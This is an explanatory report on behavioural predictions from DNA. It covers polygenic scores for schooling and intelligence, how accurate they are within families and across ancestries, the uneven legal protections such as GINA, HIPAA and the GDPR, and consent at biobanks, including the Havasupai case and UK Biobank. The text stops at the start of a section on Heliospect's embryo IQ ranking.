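# Genetic data in AI: consent, data use and the missing protections for behavioural predictions

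## Genetic data, behavioural predictions and the laws that apply to them

Genetic data is information read from a person's DNA, or derived from it. Doctors use it to diagnose disease, police forces use it to match suspects to crime scenes, and private customers use it to trace their ancestors. More recently, researchers have begun using it to estimate things other than disease, such as how many years someone will spend in school, how much they will earn and how readily they take risks. A behavioural genetic prediction is an estimate, made from DNA, of a behaviour, ability, personality trait or social outcome. These predictions are weak for any one person but better than chance, and some companies already sell them. Lawmakers wrote most genetic privacy and discrimination laws when a genetic test meant a test for disease and they worried mainly about employers and health insurers.

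### Genomes, variants and traits

A genome is all of a person's DNA. One copy has about 3 billion chemical letters, called bases, and people carry two copies, one from each parent. Most of the sequence is the same in everyone. The places where people differ are called variants, and geneticists use them to try to predict disease risk, appearance or behaviour.

Sometimes a single genetic variant is enough to cause a disease. *Genetic Data Governance in Crisis* (Ramanan, Vinod and colleagues, 2025) gives cystic fibrosis and Huntington's disease as examples, and a test for Huntington's comes close to a yes or no answer. Most traits have many causes. Thousands of variants may each have a tiny effect on height or heart disease, and diet, income and luck also play a part. Geneticists look for these variants with a genome-wide association study (GWAS), which tests a very large number of them one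 by one for a statistical link with the trait. They then add up the estimated effects into a polygenic score. People with high scores are more likely to show the trait, but any one of them may not, as *The Legal Uncertainties of Sociogenomic Polygenic Scores* (Callier and Prince, 2024) explains.

For a trait such as years of schooling, the environment includes the law and the school system. Callier and Prince cite work by Pamela Herd and colleagues, who found that the link between genetics and educational attainment grew stronger as historical constraints on women loosened. A genetic score for schooling therefore reflects when and where researchers gathered their data, as well as biology.

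### What sets genetic data apart

Each parent passes a random half of their genome to each child, so relatives share DNA, and close relatives share more than distant ones. Anyone who takes a genetic test therefore reveals something about relatives who have not. In 2018, American investigators used shared DNA to identify the Golden State Killer, a serial murderer who had escaped them for decades. They compared crime-scene DNA with profiles on GEDmatch, a public genealogy website, and filled in the family tree from public records. According to Ramanan and colleagues, the closest relatives they could identify shared only a great-great-great-grandfather with the suspect. British police use a narrower method. When a crime-scene profile has no match in the national database, they can search for likely parents, children or siblings of the culprit. The Forensic Information Databases Strategy Board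 (2025), which oversees the database, counted 39 such searches in the year to March 2025. The board's chair or a nominee must approve each search.

The U.S. *Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008* (GINA) treats relatives' test results as part of a person's own protected genetic information, out to fourth-degree relatives such as a first cousin's children. But when one person signs a consent form, the relatives have no say, and Ramanan and colleagues leave that as an open question. Kinship also weakens de-identification, the removal of names and other listed identifiers, because someone may be able to trace the DNA to a name through a distant cousin on a genealogy site. Some researchers therefore want genomic data always treated as identifiable in principle.

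DNA also stays the same for life. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2024), which regulates data protection in the UK, points out that people cannot replace their DNA if it is lost or stolen. In 2023 a hacker broke into accounts at 23andMe, a seller of direct-to-consumer genetic tests, which customers buy without a doctor's order. Accounts differ on what the hacker obtained. The New Hampshire Attorney General refers to the genetic data of 6.9 million customers in *Attorney General John M Formella Announces $18 Million Multistate Settlement with 23andMe*. Ramanan and colleagues write that the hacker accessed 14,000 profiles and obtained ancestry information and relatives' names, but no genetic data. Ancestry results are derived from DNA, so the two accounts may disagree less than they appear to.

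Old genetic data can support new behavioural predictions. Someone who gave a sample to a heart study fifteen years ago disclosed very little about their likely schooling, because nobody yet knew which variants to add up. The same file now reveals more because the studies used to interpret it have grown. The ICO warns that genomic information once thought unimportant may become significant personal data as research advances. Researchers can also add inferred variants to the file. *How access to new ancestry data will help to tackle disease* describes how Our Future Health, the British research programme that published it, read variants at chosen points in its volunteers' DNA and then inferred millions more. This works because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together.

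### Who holds it

Ramanan and colleagues sort the holders into four groups: research bodies, companies that sell tests to consumers, clinics, and police and other government agencies.

Researchers work largely from biobanks, stores of biological samples and linked personal data. UK Biobank has genetic and medical data from 500,000 people who were aged 40 to 69 when they joined. The US programme All of Us is now larger. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2026), which runs it, reported in June 2026 that more than 883,000 people had enrolled and that scientists could use data from 747,000 of them. The release included over 535,000 whole genomes, nearly 482,000 health records, and survey answers about participants' social circumstances and behaviour, the kind of data behavioural studies need alongside DNA. In the same month, Our Future Health listed genetic data for 755,000 volunteers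 in *New and enhanced data sets added to our researcher database* (2026). About 1.6 million volunteers have given blood, so the programme could double its genetic dataset without recruiting anyone new.

The testing companies hold far more. Ancestry, in *For Generations To Come* (2026), puts its DNA network at over 29 million people. The DNA Geek, a genealogy blog, calculates in *Database Sizes* (2026) that this is more than all the other genealogical databases combined, and gives 9.6 million kits for MyHeritage. 23andMe, now a nonprofit after going through bankruptcy, has the DNA of about 13 million users, according to Bloomberg Law in *23andMe Is Back as Nonprofit Aiming to Reach 100 Million Users* (2026). 23andMe's founder, Anne Wojcicki, told Bloomberg that "particularly in an AI world, you want hundreds of millions". These counts overlap because keen genealogists often test with several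 companies. Clinics keep the results of tests that doctors ordered in many separate medical records.

Police databases are as large as the commercial ones but hold much less genetic information about each person. *CODIS and NDIS Update 2026* (ISHI, 2026), the abstract of a conference talk by the FBI's custodian of the US national DNA database, reports over 26.5 million offender profiles, which appear to include people arrested but not convicted. *National and state-level datasets of United States forensic DNA databases 2001–2025* (Pryor, Ranka and colleagues, 2025) records 441,181 offender profiles in the same database at the end of 2000. Immigration enforcement now accounts for much of the growth. *Raiding the Genome* (Georgetown Law, 2024, since updated) counts more than 3.3 million profiles from immigration and other federal detainees by December 2025, about 995,000 of them added that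 year. In the UK, the Home Office's *Biometrics* (2026) estimated that 6.2 million people were on the national database in September 2025.

A police DNA profile is a poor basis for predicting behaviour. US profiles record a standard set of 20 short repeated stretches of DNA that are used to tell people apart, whereas a polygenic score may need thousands of variants from across the genome. But the FBI also keeps the biological sample, according to Biometric Update's *Immigration enforcement drives surge in FBI DNA database*. A laboratory could technically read the rest of the genome from that sample.

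### From sample to decision

Data moves between these groups. Ramanan and colleagues give the example of Orchid Health, a private company that uses variant effects published by researchers to score embryos. Volunteers gave their DNA for research, and a couple at a fertility clinic later uses the results to choose an embryo. Five stages lie between the donation and the choice, and the main law that applies is different at each.

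1. Collection, when someone takes a sample and reads the DNA. For US research the main law is the Common Rule, a federal policy on informed consent and ethics review.
2. Reuse, when a holder puts the data to a purpose other than the original one. HIPAA, the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, restricts this for healthcare providers and health insurers, but not once the data is de-identified.
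3. Training, when researchers or companies fit a statistical model to the data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has a UK version, governs this as long as the data counts as personal, and gives genetic data special protection.
4. Prediction, when someone applies the model to a particular person's DNA. For tests sold to American consumers the main rule is the federal ban on deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces; the Food and Drug Administration deals only with high-risk medical tests.
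5. Decision, when someone acts on the prediction. GINA forbids American employers and health insurers to discriminate on the basis of genetic information.

The GDPR applies at all five stages because it covers personal data wherever it goes. The American laws cover only particular holders and uses, so a file can leave the scope of one law without coming under another.

Some uses of genetic predictions are still hypothetical. In 2024 the ICO thought that in five to seven years schools might seek to use polygenic scores to identify pupils with special educational needs, and that in ten or more years insurers might take an interest. It presented these as scenarios and did not endorse them or find them lawful. For embryo selection, however, Callier and Prince report that companies already test for some social and behavioural traits.

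### Why behaviour is harder ground than disease

A disease prediction can often help the patient, for example by prompting earlier screening or a change of diet. A low genetic score for schooling offers much less benefit, and it ranks people on a scale that others use to allocate places and jobs. It can also make the effects of bad schools or discrimination look like traits of the pupil. Callier and Prince report that critics think genetic research cannot get at the most important causes of unequal outcomes, including structural racism. Supporters answer that polygenic scores can help to expose unfairness. If people in one district have high scores for schooling but still leave school early, something in their environment is probably holding them back. This is a reasonable argument for research on groups, but it does little to justify scoring an individual applicant. The line between behavioural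 and medical predictions is also unclear for traits such as aggression and depression, which matters wherever a law protects only medical data.

Governments have acted on claims of this kind before, with hardly any science behind them. According to Congress's findings in GINA, Indiana passed the first eugenic sterilisation law in 1907, and a majority of states had adopted one by 1981. The laws targeted people with presumed genetic "defects", including blindness, epilepsy, mental illness and what GINA calls "mental retardation". In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld the practice in *Buck v. Bell*, the case of Carrie Buck, whom Virginia had sent to a state institution. Nazi Germany later took up the American model. States have since repealed many of these laws, but Callier and Prince note that forced sterilisation remains legal in some jurisdictions. They also link eugenics to bans on interracial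 marriage, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1967, and to early twentieth-century immigration restrictions. Genetic research is still misused. In 2022 a gunman who committed a racist mass murder at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, drew on a distorted version of it to support his ideology.

Disease testing has a bad record too. In the early 1970s, American states began to require sickle-cell screening of all African Americans, which led to discrimination and needless fear, according to the U.S. Congress. In 1972 Congress made federal money conditional on testing being voluntary. The difference between disease testing and behavioural prediction is therefore one of degree, though a large one. Still, it is odd that Congress cited the sterilisation laws, many of which targeted people with supposed mental defects, as a reason to act in 2008 but legislated only for health insurance and employment.

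### Uneven protection

The legal protection for an American's file of genetic variants depends on who holds it and whether it includes the person's name. HIPAA protects the file in a hospital's records. HIPAA does not apply to the file at 23andMe or Ancestry, though the customer's state may give them a right to have it deleted. If a research group receives the file without the person's name, HIPAA and the Common Rule generally do not apply.

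Legal protection against decisions based on genetic data depends on the state and the type of decision. GINA does not apply to schools or to life, disability or long-term care insurance. Florida bars genetic discrimination in all three kinds of insurance, while Massachusetts and New Mexico let life insurers use genetic data if it is actuarially sound. California extends protection to housing and to bodies that receive state funds. Georgia's statute covers health insurers but not employers, so only GINA applies to employers there.

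The law gives genetic data some protection, but most of the rules were written with disease in mind, and Callier and Prince conclude that the medical protections "do not clearly extend to polygenic scores". The claim to test is that protection against the misuse of behavioural predictions is uneven but not wholly absent, and that it depends on who holds the data, whether a name is still attached, what kind of trait the score is for, and who makes the decision. Protection could turn out to be weaker or stronger than this claim suggests. If courts held that a score for schooling or risk-taking is not "genetic information" under GINA, little federal protection would remain at the point of decision in the United States. The gaps in the genetic statutes would matter much less if general laws on personal data, disability or automated decisions covered such scores.

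## How DNA is used to predict behaviour, and how accurate the predictions are

To predict behaviour from DNA, researchers need a large group of people whose DNA and behaviour are both on record. They have studied schooling more than any other social trait, largely because it is easy to measure and most health surveys already include a question about it.

### From a GWAS to a polygenic score

At a typical variant, the DNA letter comes in two versions, and each person has zero, one or two copies of a given version. In a genome-wide association study (GWAS) of schooling, researchers check at each variant whether people with more copies stayed in education longer. The average difference in schooling per copy is the variant's effect size. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, ten million tests would produce about half a million false links by chance. Geneticists therefore count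 a link only if chance would produce one that strong fewer than five times in 100 million.

Ancestry can also create false links between genetic variants and behaviour. In a sample that mixed people from China and Germany, any variant more common in China would appear linked to using chopsticks. Researchers reduce this problem by studying one ancestry group at a time and adjusting for smaller ancestry differences within it.

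*Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families* (Okbay, Wu and colleagues, 2022) combined data on just over 3 million people, all of European genetic ancestry. About three-quarters were 23andMe customers, and the rest came from UK Biobank and 69 other studies. The team tested about 10 million variants and found 3,952 separate links with years of schooling. The effects are tiny. One extra copy of the median variant is associated with 1.4 more weeks of schooling, and an extra copy of a variant near the top of the range with 3.5 weeks.

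None of these variants is a "gene for" schooling. A variant that researchers tested may only sit near one that affects schooling and be inherited with it. According to *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026), almost all the variants used in such scores lie in stretches of DNA with no known function.

For one person, the polygenic score is:

score = (β₁ × x₁) + (β₂ × x₂) + … + (βₘ × xₘ)

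Here x₁ is the number of copies the person has of variant 1 (0, 1 or 2), β₁ is that variant's effect size from the GWAS, and m is the number of variants. Suppose a score used only three variants, A, B and C, with effects of +1.4, +3.5 and −0.9 weeks of schooling per copy. Someone with two copies of A, none of B and one of C would score (1.4 × 2) + (3.5 × 0) + (−0.9 × 1) = 1.9 weeks. Someone with no copies of A, one of B and two of C would score almost the same, 3.5 − 1.8 = 1.7 weeks, even though the two people differ at all three variants.

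Real scores use far more variants. *An Updated Polygenic Index Repository* (Alemu, Terskaya and colleagues, 2025) uses about 2.9 million. Most fall short of the GWAS threshold, but together they still improve predictions. When Okbay's team used only the variants that passed, their score was little more than half as accurate. Neighbouring variants are often inherited together, so adding up their raw effects would count the same signal many times. To avoid this, researchers first use software to shrink the weights. They then rescale the score so that the average in a comparison group is 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1. A person's score therefore shows where they stand relative to that group, and it can change if the group changes.

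### What the accuracy figures mean

Geneticists usually report accuracy as variance explained, or R², which is the share of the variation in a trait that the score accounts for. It ranges from 0, when the score predicts none of the variation, to 1, when it predicts all of it. The figures for schooling are normally the increase in R² when the score is added to a prediction that already uses sex, year of birth and ancestry.

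The best results for schooling have an R² close to 0.15. At that value, the correlation between score and trait is √0.15, or about 0.39, so someone one standard deviation above average on the score is expected to be 0.39 standard deviations above average on the trait. The standard deviation around that prediction is √(1 − 0.15), or about 0.92, compared with 1 when the score is unknown. If the standard deviation of schooling is three years, this person is expected to have 1.2 more years of schooling than average, give or take 2.8.

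The score reduces the uncertainty by only 8%. If the trait follows a bell curve, about a third of people with this above-average score will be below average on the trait. In a random pair of strangers, the one with the higher score will also be higher on the trait about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The same score can look much more predictive when researchers compare the extremes. Okbay and colleagues divided a sample of younger American adults into ten equal groups by score. In the lowest group, 7.3% had a college degree, compared with 70.7% in the highest. Among Americans over 50, the figures were 6.8% and 53.0%. Even in the younger sample's highest group, 29% had no degree. The team concluded that their score "cannot be used to meaningfully predict an individual's" schooling.

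That is fair advice for someone wondering about their own future, but it is less reassuring when institutions use the predictions. A lender or college that ranks thousands of applicants can benefit from a predictor that is right slightly more often than chance, even though it harms the applicants it misjudges.

### How accurate the scores are

Okbay and colleagues tested their score on people they had kept out of the GWAS. It explained 15.8% of the variance in schooling in the younger American sample and 12.0% in the older one, the source of the often-quoted range of 12–16%. The previous study, of 1.1 million people, had reached 11–13%. Nearly tripling the sample added only a few percentage points, and the team saw clearly diminishing returns for prediction from larger samples.

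Predictions of schooling have not improved sharply since then. Alemu and colleagues, who maintain a shared library of scores for 61 traits, report that their schooling score has improved by about 3 percentage points since the library's first version. That version came out in 2021, before the study of 3 million people, so much of the gain probably reflects catching up with that study.

Intelligence is harder to study because people have to sit a test. A GWAS of about 270,000 people produced a score that explains about 5% of the variance in adult intelligence, according to the journal version of *Charting the cognitive development of children*. Adding the data on schooling improves the prediction. An earlier version of the paper, *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* (Lin and Plomin, 2025), followed 10,000 white British children using a combined score.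 The score explained almost none of the variance in cognitive ability in infancy but 12% by early adulthood, and 15% for a general measure pooled across ages.

In UK Biobank, 38% of participants never took the reasoning test. In *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power*, van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues (2026) estimated scores for about 172,000 of them from 82 other facts about each person. Among people who had taken the test, the estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the real scores. Adding the people who never took the test to the training data made the resulting polygenic score for intelligence 1.15 times as accurate. The team warns that the estimates probably also reflect social circumstances and are no substitute for a test.

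Accuracy also depends on what the user already knows. In *Beyond years of schooling*, Kvalvik, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Norwegians one educational stage at a time. Among people who had finished high school, the score explained about 5% of the differences in who went on to a bachelor's degree, on a measure designed for yes-or-no outcomes. It explained less at the postgraduate stages. A university whose applicants have all finished high school would learn less from the score than the headline figure suggests.

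The scores are much weaker for most other social traits. Researchers have built scores for almost 60 of these traits, including loneliness, risk tolerance and age at first birth. Callier and Prince report that most of these scores explain less than 3% of the variance. The score for income explains 2% (an R² of 0.02), which is equivalent to a correlation of 0.14.

| Trait | People tested | Variance explained | Source |
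|---|---|---|---|
| Years of schooling | Americans of European ancestry | 12–16% | Okbay and colleagues |
| School grade average | Younger Americans of European ancestry | 12.3% | Okbay and colleagues |
| General cognitive ability | White British young adults | 12% | Lin and Plomin |
| Progress from high school to a bachelor's degree | Norwegians | about 5% | Kvalvik and colleagues |
| Income | General population | about 2% | Callier and Prince |
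| Same-sex sexual behaviour | General population | under 1% | Callier and Prince |

A simple question about a child's family can predict education as well as the best polygenic scores. In rich countries, the correlation between a mother's years of schooling and her child's is typically between 0.3 and 0.5, an R² of 0.09 to 0.25. Krapohl and Plomin (2015), in *Genetic link between family socioeconomic status and children's educational achievement*, call family socioeconomic status one of the best predictors of how children do at school. The polygenic score they had at the time explained about 3% of the variance in exam results at 16 and about 2.5% of the variance in family socioeconomic status. Because the two predictors overlap, DNA adds less information when a child's background is already known. Non and Cerdeña (2023), in *Considerations, Caveats, and Suggestions for the Use of Polygenic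 Scores*, add that researchers can measure a child's environment without an expensive GWAS.

### Why accuracy falls within families

Each child inherits a random half of each parent's DNA, so differences between siblings' genetic scores are due to chance. Scores for schooling predict differences between siblings much less accurately than differences between strangers. If the scores worked only through a person's own genes, they would predict both equally well.

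Okbay and colleagues checked this with about 53,000 people with a sibling in the data and 3,500 with both parents in it. After they adjusted for the parents' scores, the link between a person's own score and their schooling fell to 55.6% of its former size. Since R² depends on the square of the link, only about 31% of the score's R² came from the person's own genes. In the worked example above, two strangers whose scores are one standard deviation apart are expected to differ by 0.39 on the trait, but two siblings with the same gap by only about 0.22.

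Several things inflate the figure for strangers. A mother with a high score for schooling tends to be better educated, and she may read to her child more or live near a better school. Her child inherits half her variants, so in an ordinary GWAS, part of the home's effect looks like an effect of the child's DNA. Ancestry differences that the analysis doesn't fully correct for also inflate the figure. *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*, which pools family data on 34 traits, finds distortions for 27 of them and identifies ancestry as the likely main cause. People also choose partners who resemble them. In Okbay's data, the correlation between partners' schooling scores was 0.175, whereas matching on education alone would produce only 0.031.

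The drop is larger for social traits than for physical ones. Alemu and colleagues estimate that 51% of the link remains for schooling, 46% for age at first birth, and 63% for both cannabis use and religious attendance, compared with 92% for height. None of the blood tests and other biological markers they examined showed a clear drop. For cognitive performance, 82% of the link remains, a drop of 18%. An older twin study, *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction*, found a drop of 48% for IQ. The newer estimate deserves more weight because the samples are larger, but the two results are far enough apart that the figure for intelligence is not settled.

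Some of the genetic signal is real, however. Corfield, Shadrin and colleagues (2026), in *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning*, used the DNA of more than 40,000 Norwegian children and both their parents. They estimated that common variants could in principle account for 31% of the variation in national school test results at age 10, or 22% after allowing for the parents' genes. They also found that children in the top tenth of test results had inherited slightly higher schooling scores than the average of their two parents. Family wealth cannot explain this difference, because it does not affect which half of a parent's genome a child receives. Non and Cerdeña go too far when they write that the effect of the 2022 schooling score "vanished" after adjustment for relatives' scores, because about half of it remained.

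Researchers can remove most of the distortion by building scores directly from family data, but few studies have enough families. Straub, Harerimana and colleagues report in *Towards unified best practices in behavioural and social science genetics* that scores from the largest family-based GWAS explained a median of 0.1% of the variance in behavioural traits. That figure mostly reflects small samples and should rise as family studies grow.

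### Predicting an outcome and causing it

A genetic score can predict how long people stay in school even if its variants don't cause them to stay. An employer comparing unrelated applicants would benefit from the score's full accuracy, including the part that comes from family background, but would in effect be selecting partly on parents' advantages. Parents choosing between embryos get no benefit from that part, because all their embryos have the same parents. For them, the relevant figure is the score's accuracy within families, including when a company advertises predictions of IQ.

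A genetic variant may cause an outcome through the way society treats the people who carry it. In a thought experiment usually credited to the sociologist Christopher Jencks, a country refuses to send red-haired children to school. Variants for red hair would then reduce schooling, and researchers comparing family members would rightly count them as a cause, but the remedy would be to change the school rules. Alemu and colleagues likewise warn that "causal" does not mean "immutable". Straub and colleagues want researchers to state whether they are trying to predict an outcome or explain it, since the two aims need different methods. They describe scores for traits such as cognitive ability as "proxies of proxies", because researchers can measure the trait only indirectly.

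### Why accuracy falls in other populations

Scores that predict schooling are much less accurate in Americans of African ancestry than in those of European ancestry. Okbay and colleagues found that their score explained 1.3% of the variance among Americans of African ancestry in the older sample and 2.3% in the younger one, which is 11% and 15% of its accuracy in Americans of European ancestry. Scores for traits in general retain more of their accuracy, with estimates of 22% and 36%.

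Part of the reason is biological. Some variants are common in one population and rare in another, and populations also differ in which neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so a variant that works as a marker in Europeans may be a poor marker elsewhere. Okbay's team calculated that these differences explain only part of the loss of accuracy, and less of it for schooling than for height or body mass index. Different environments probably account for some of the rest.

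The remedy is more data from other populations, but such data are still scarce. Non and Cerdeña note that over 80% of GWAS participants are of European descent. The library run by Alemu and colleagues still covers only people of European ancestry because, for most traits, no study of another group is large enough.

Because genetic scores transfer poorly between ancestry groups, comparing the groups' scores is misleading as well as inaccurate. Non and Cerdeña give the example of schizophrenia, for which people of African ancestry receive lower scores than other groups although the disease is about equally common. An institution that ranked applicants of different ancestries on a single scale would make this mistake with each of them.

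Accuracy varies even among people of the same ancestry. Non and Cerdeña describe an analysis of more than 300,000 white British people in which researchers built a schooling score from the quarter with the lowest socioeconomic status. The score was twice as accurate for that quarter as for the highest. Accuracy can also change over time. *Genetic associations with education have increased and are patterned by socioeconomic context* compares Britons born in 1946, 1958 and 1970. The link between genetic scores and education grew stronger over that period, while the share of people with a degree rose from 9% to 31%. Fraemke, Willems and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Associations With Educational Attainment in East Versus West Germany*, report that differences in this link between East and West emerged after reunification.

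These shifts don't seem to follow a simple rule. *Within- and between-family genetic effects on educational achievement vary across countries* (2026) found no consistent pattern by children's age or by whether a country sorts pupils into different types of school. This is a problem for anyone who wants to score children today, because the weights come largely from adults who left school decades ago. Nobody can check how well the weights work for today's pupils until those pupils finish their education.

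### Neural networks and genomic language models

All the scores described so far are linear, meaning that each extra copy of a variant adds the same amount, whatever other variants the person has. A neural network can instead let the effect of one variant depend on others. Fritzsche, Akyüz and colleagues (2023) explain in *Ethical layering in AI-driven polygenic risk scores* that the network does this by passing the variants through several layers, each combining the results of the one before. They cite work in which a neural network improved predictions of breast cancer.

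A neural network may find little in the genetics of schooling that a linear model misses. Okbay and colleagues looked for dominance, a non-linear pattern in which two copies of a variant have more or less than twice the effect of one. In 2.6 million people they found no significant case, and the combined dominance contribution of common variants was indistinguishable from zero. Interactions between variants in different parts of the genome could still matter, though the team thinks these are probably small and says that measuring them will take even larger samples.

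Predictions of schooling and intelligence have recently improved because of more data and better weights, but the scores are still weighted sums. Machine learning has so far helped more with measuring the traits than with analysing the DNA. For example, Van den Berg and colleagues filled in missing test results using matrix completion, which is also common in film recommendation systems. A neural network that combined DNA with health records or family background might well predict behaviour better than DNA alone, but much of the improvement would come from the additional data.

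Genomic language models are neural networks trained to predict DNA sequence, much as a text model predicts words. They can help researchers judge whether a variant is likely to disrupt a gene. A model trained only on DNA sequences has no data on how long anyone stayed in school, so it cannot produce a schooling score without a GWAS or similar data. It could plausibly help researchers identify which of several neighbouring variants affects a trait, which might make scores more portable.

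It might also help with rare variants, which ordinary scores leave out. Van den Berg and colleagues found 26 genes in which rare damaging variants are associated with lower reasoning scores, often by 0.25 to 1 standard deviation. For one of these genes, only 57 of 438,285 people had such a variant. Including rare variants would therefore barely change accuracy across a whole population, but it could greatly change the prediction for a carrier.

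The choice of method also affects who can make predictions. The weights for a linear score are often public, so anyone with a person's DNA file can calculate it. Training a neural network requires the DNA and traits of each person in the training group, as Fritzsche and colleagues point out. A shift to neural networks would increase demand for access to biobanks and raise the question of how much a model memorises about the people in them.

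### Scientific value and calls for caution

Supporters of this research value the scores mainly as a tool for studying groups. Social scientists can use participants' scores to examine how genes and circumstances work together, for example whether an extra year of school changes the effect of genetic variants on health in middle age. Okbay and colleagues also found that their schooling score helps predict ten common diseases. On average, it explained about half as much of the variation in disease risk as scores built for the diseases themselves, and most of this information was missing from the disease scores.

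The same result makes it even harder to separate medical traits from social ones. Waltz, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing social and medical traits*, interviewed 47 scientists who build or use polygenic scores. The scientists broadly agreed that the distinction is ambiguous, and one said that where to draw the line "is not really a scientific question". Some who doubted the distinction still accepted that regulators and insurers may need one.

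Non and Cerdeña "urge extreme caution" with scores for social and behavioural traits. They think researchers should not calculate scores for outcomes such as unemployment or receiving welfare benefits, because the risk of racist interpretations outweighs any benefit. They also doubt proposals to use scores to target help in schools, since a child's score may partly reflect their home environment. Their strongest arguments concern portability and family background, where later and larger studies support much of what they say. Their claim that GWAS findings generally fail to replicate is weaker. When Okbay and colleagues tested earlier findings on schooling in new data, the findings replicated about as well as statistical theory predicted.

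Many researchers hold a position between these two. Straub and colleagues, early-career scientists in the field, want the work to continue but call for clear norms on how the scores are used, before companies and institutions start using them in harmful ways. Porneso describes how the field split over embryo-selection companies once it emerged that fellow geneticists were behind some of them. In an interview with Waltz's team, one scientist proposed that review boards assess the likely benefit or harm of each study of polygenic scores before it begins.

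## What people agree to when they give their DNA

Many people whose DNA helped build today's polygenic scores agreed to take part in research before those scores existed. To give informed consent, people must be able to make the decision, understand the relevant facts and agree freely. *Consent and its discontents* (Barn, 2025) applies two further points from other philosophers to UK Biobank. Alan Wertheimer held that deception can invalidate consent, and in Barn's reading this includes failing to disclose something important. Onora O'Neill held that people always consent to an action under some description. Someone who gives blood for "a study of diabetes" has not agreed to "a study of schizophrenia", even though the blood draw is the same.

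With specific consent, researchers describe one study and ask again before starting another. This suits a drug trial, but a biobank exists to support studies that nobody has yet designed. Most large biobanks therefore use broad consent, in which participants agree to a general kind of future research without a list of studies. Barn thinks UK Biobank chose it mainly because contacting 500,000 people about every project would have cost too much. With dynamic consent, participants can see new studies and change their answers over time, usually through a website or app. Granular consent divides the agreement into separate choices, such as yes to cancer research and no to commercial companies, which stand until the participant changes them.

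Under broad consent, a committee makes the decisions that participants would otherwise make. Barn cites the ethicist Heather Widdows, who warned that this arrangement is only as good as its oversight. UK Biobank began with an independent Ethics and Governance Council but later replaced it with an advisory committee of its own board. People involved in running the biobank have described access to its data as "relatively permissive".

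Participants can withdraw, but they would have to keep up with the research to use that right well. BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* reports that more than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used the data, producing over 18,000 publications.

### What the forms cover

In UK Biobank's *Consent Form* (2006), volunteers gave permission for their samples and records to be used "for health-related research purposes", even after they died or lost mental capacity. UK Biobank's *Information Leaflet* (2010) told volunteers that they could not give permission for "some, but not other, types of research", and that anyone unwilling to accept this could not join.

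Neither document mentions AI, but the agreement can still cover AI training because volunteers consented to a purpose rather than a list of methods. A neural network that predicts heart disease is as health-related as the simpler statistics that came before it. The agreement less clearly covers a model that leaves the biobank and is used for another purpose, or one that retains traces of the people it was trained on. There is a similar dispute over NHS medical records. *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), by the privacy campaign group medConfidential, accuses researchers who trained a large model on patient records of working around patients' choices.

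The leaflet told volunteers that researchers with access to the data could include "commercial companies looking for new treatments". Barn found that approved users also include insurers and companies that sell ancestry tests, such as 23andMe. The leaflet had promised that insurers "will not be given any individual's information, samples or test results". Many people took this to mean that insurers would get no data, and there was an outcry in 2023 when the press reported that insurers had received some. Barn reads the promise as covering only data that identifies someone. UK Biobank replied that participants had agreed to health-related research by all types of organisation, and that better assessment of disease risk is in the public interest.

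Barn objects that giving only examples about treatment after a general phrase like "health-related" creates a false impression of what the phrase covers. This is persuasive, since most readers use examples to work out what such a phrase means. But Barn did not survey participants, so the claim about what they understood is based on the wording of the documents and the public reaction.

The All of Us Research Program (2020) used a much wider and blunter form in the United States. The program told volunteers that research "may be on nearly any topic", that drug companies and amateur scientists could use the data, and that some of the methods "may not even be invented yet". This wording clearly covers AI, although the form does not mention it by name. Behavioural prediction also falls within "nearly any topic". The program also warned volunteers that others could use data on race and ethnicity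 "to support harmful ideas about groups".

The American programme also promised not to tell insurers, employers, banks or schools about anyone's DNA. But this promise would not stop a school from buying a test developed with the programme's data and using it on its pupils.

People seem to understand the basics of the American form. In *Assessment of the All of Us research program's informed consent process*, Doerr, Moore and colleagues (2021) analysed nearly 250,000 participants' answers to questions about what they had agreed to. More than 95% could answer basic questions correctly, such as how the programme differs from medical care. Understanding that difference is much easier than foreseeing what researchers might predict from the data, which nobody could do with a form this broad.

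Testing companies usually ask for research consent separately from the purchase. Ramanan and colleagues note that 23andMe, for example, lets customers choose whether to share their samples in studies with third parties. The company's research has included behaviour, and its customers supplied most of the data for the large study of schooling by Okbay and colleagues. Someone who bought a kit to learn about their ancestors and agreed to research may therefore have helped to build a score for educational attainment.

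### The Havasupai case

The Havasupai are a small Native American tribe who live in the Grand Canyon in Arizona and have high rates of diabetes. From 1990, researchers from Arizona State University collected blood from members of the tribe, who understood that it was for research on diabetes. The researchers and their colleagues later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the ancient migration of peoples into the Americas. In 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, learned of the other studies when she attended a doctoral student's presentation at the university.

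The work on schizophrenia and inbreeding carried a stigma for everyone in a community of a few hundred people, including those who had given no blood. The migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins in the canyon. Members sued, and in 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 of them and return the remaining samples.

The consent form referred to research on the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders", and the geneticist who led the work maintained that she had permission for wider studies. The parties settled, so no court decided whether she was right. Taken literally, the wording covers research on schizophrenia but not on ancient migration. But the donors had agreed to the project that researchers described to them in person, and a single word on a form did little to change that description. A biobank that relied on a similar phrase to justify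 behavioural prediction might comply with its consent form and still leave donors feeling just as betrayed.

### Heliospect and UK Biobank

In October 2024 The Guardian reported that the American company Heliospect Genomics was offering to rank couples' IVF embryos by predicted IQ. The newspaper drew on undercover recordings by the anti-racism group Hope Not Hate. Heliospect's staff claimed that their methods could raise IQ by more than six points, and quoted prices of up to $50,000 for testing 100 embryos. According to Fox News, the company told The Guardian that it did not condone "elite selection" or the industrial-scale production of embryos, and had no plans to screen for personality.

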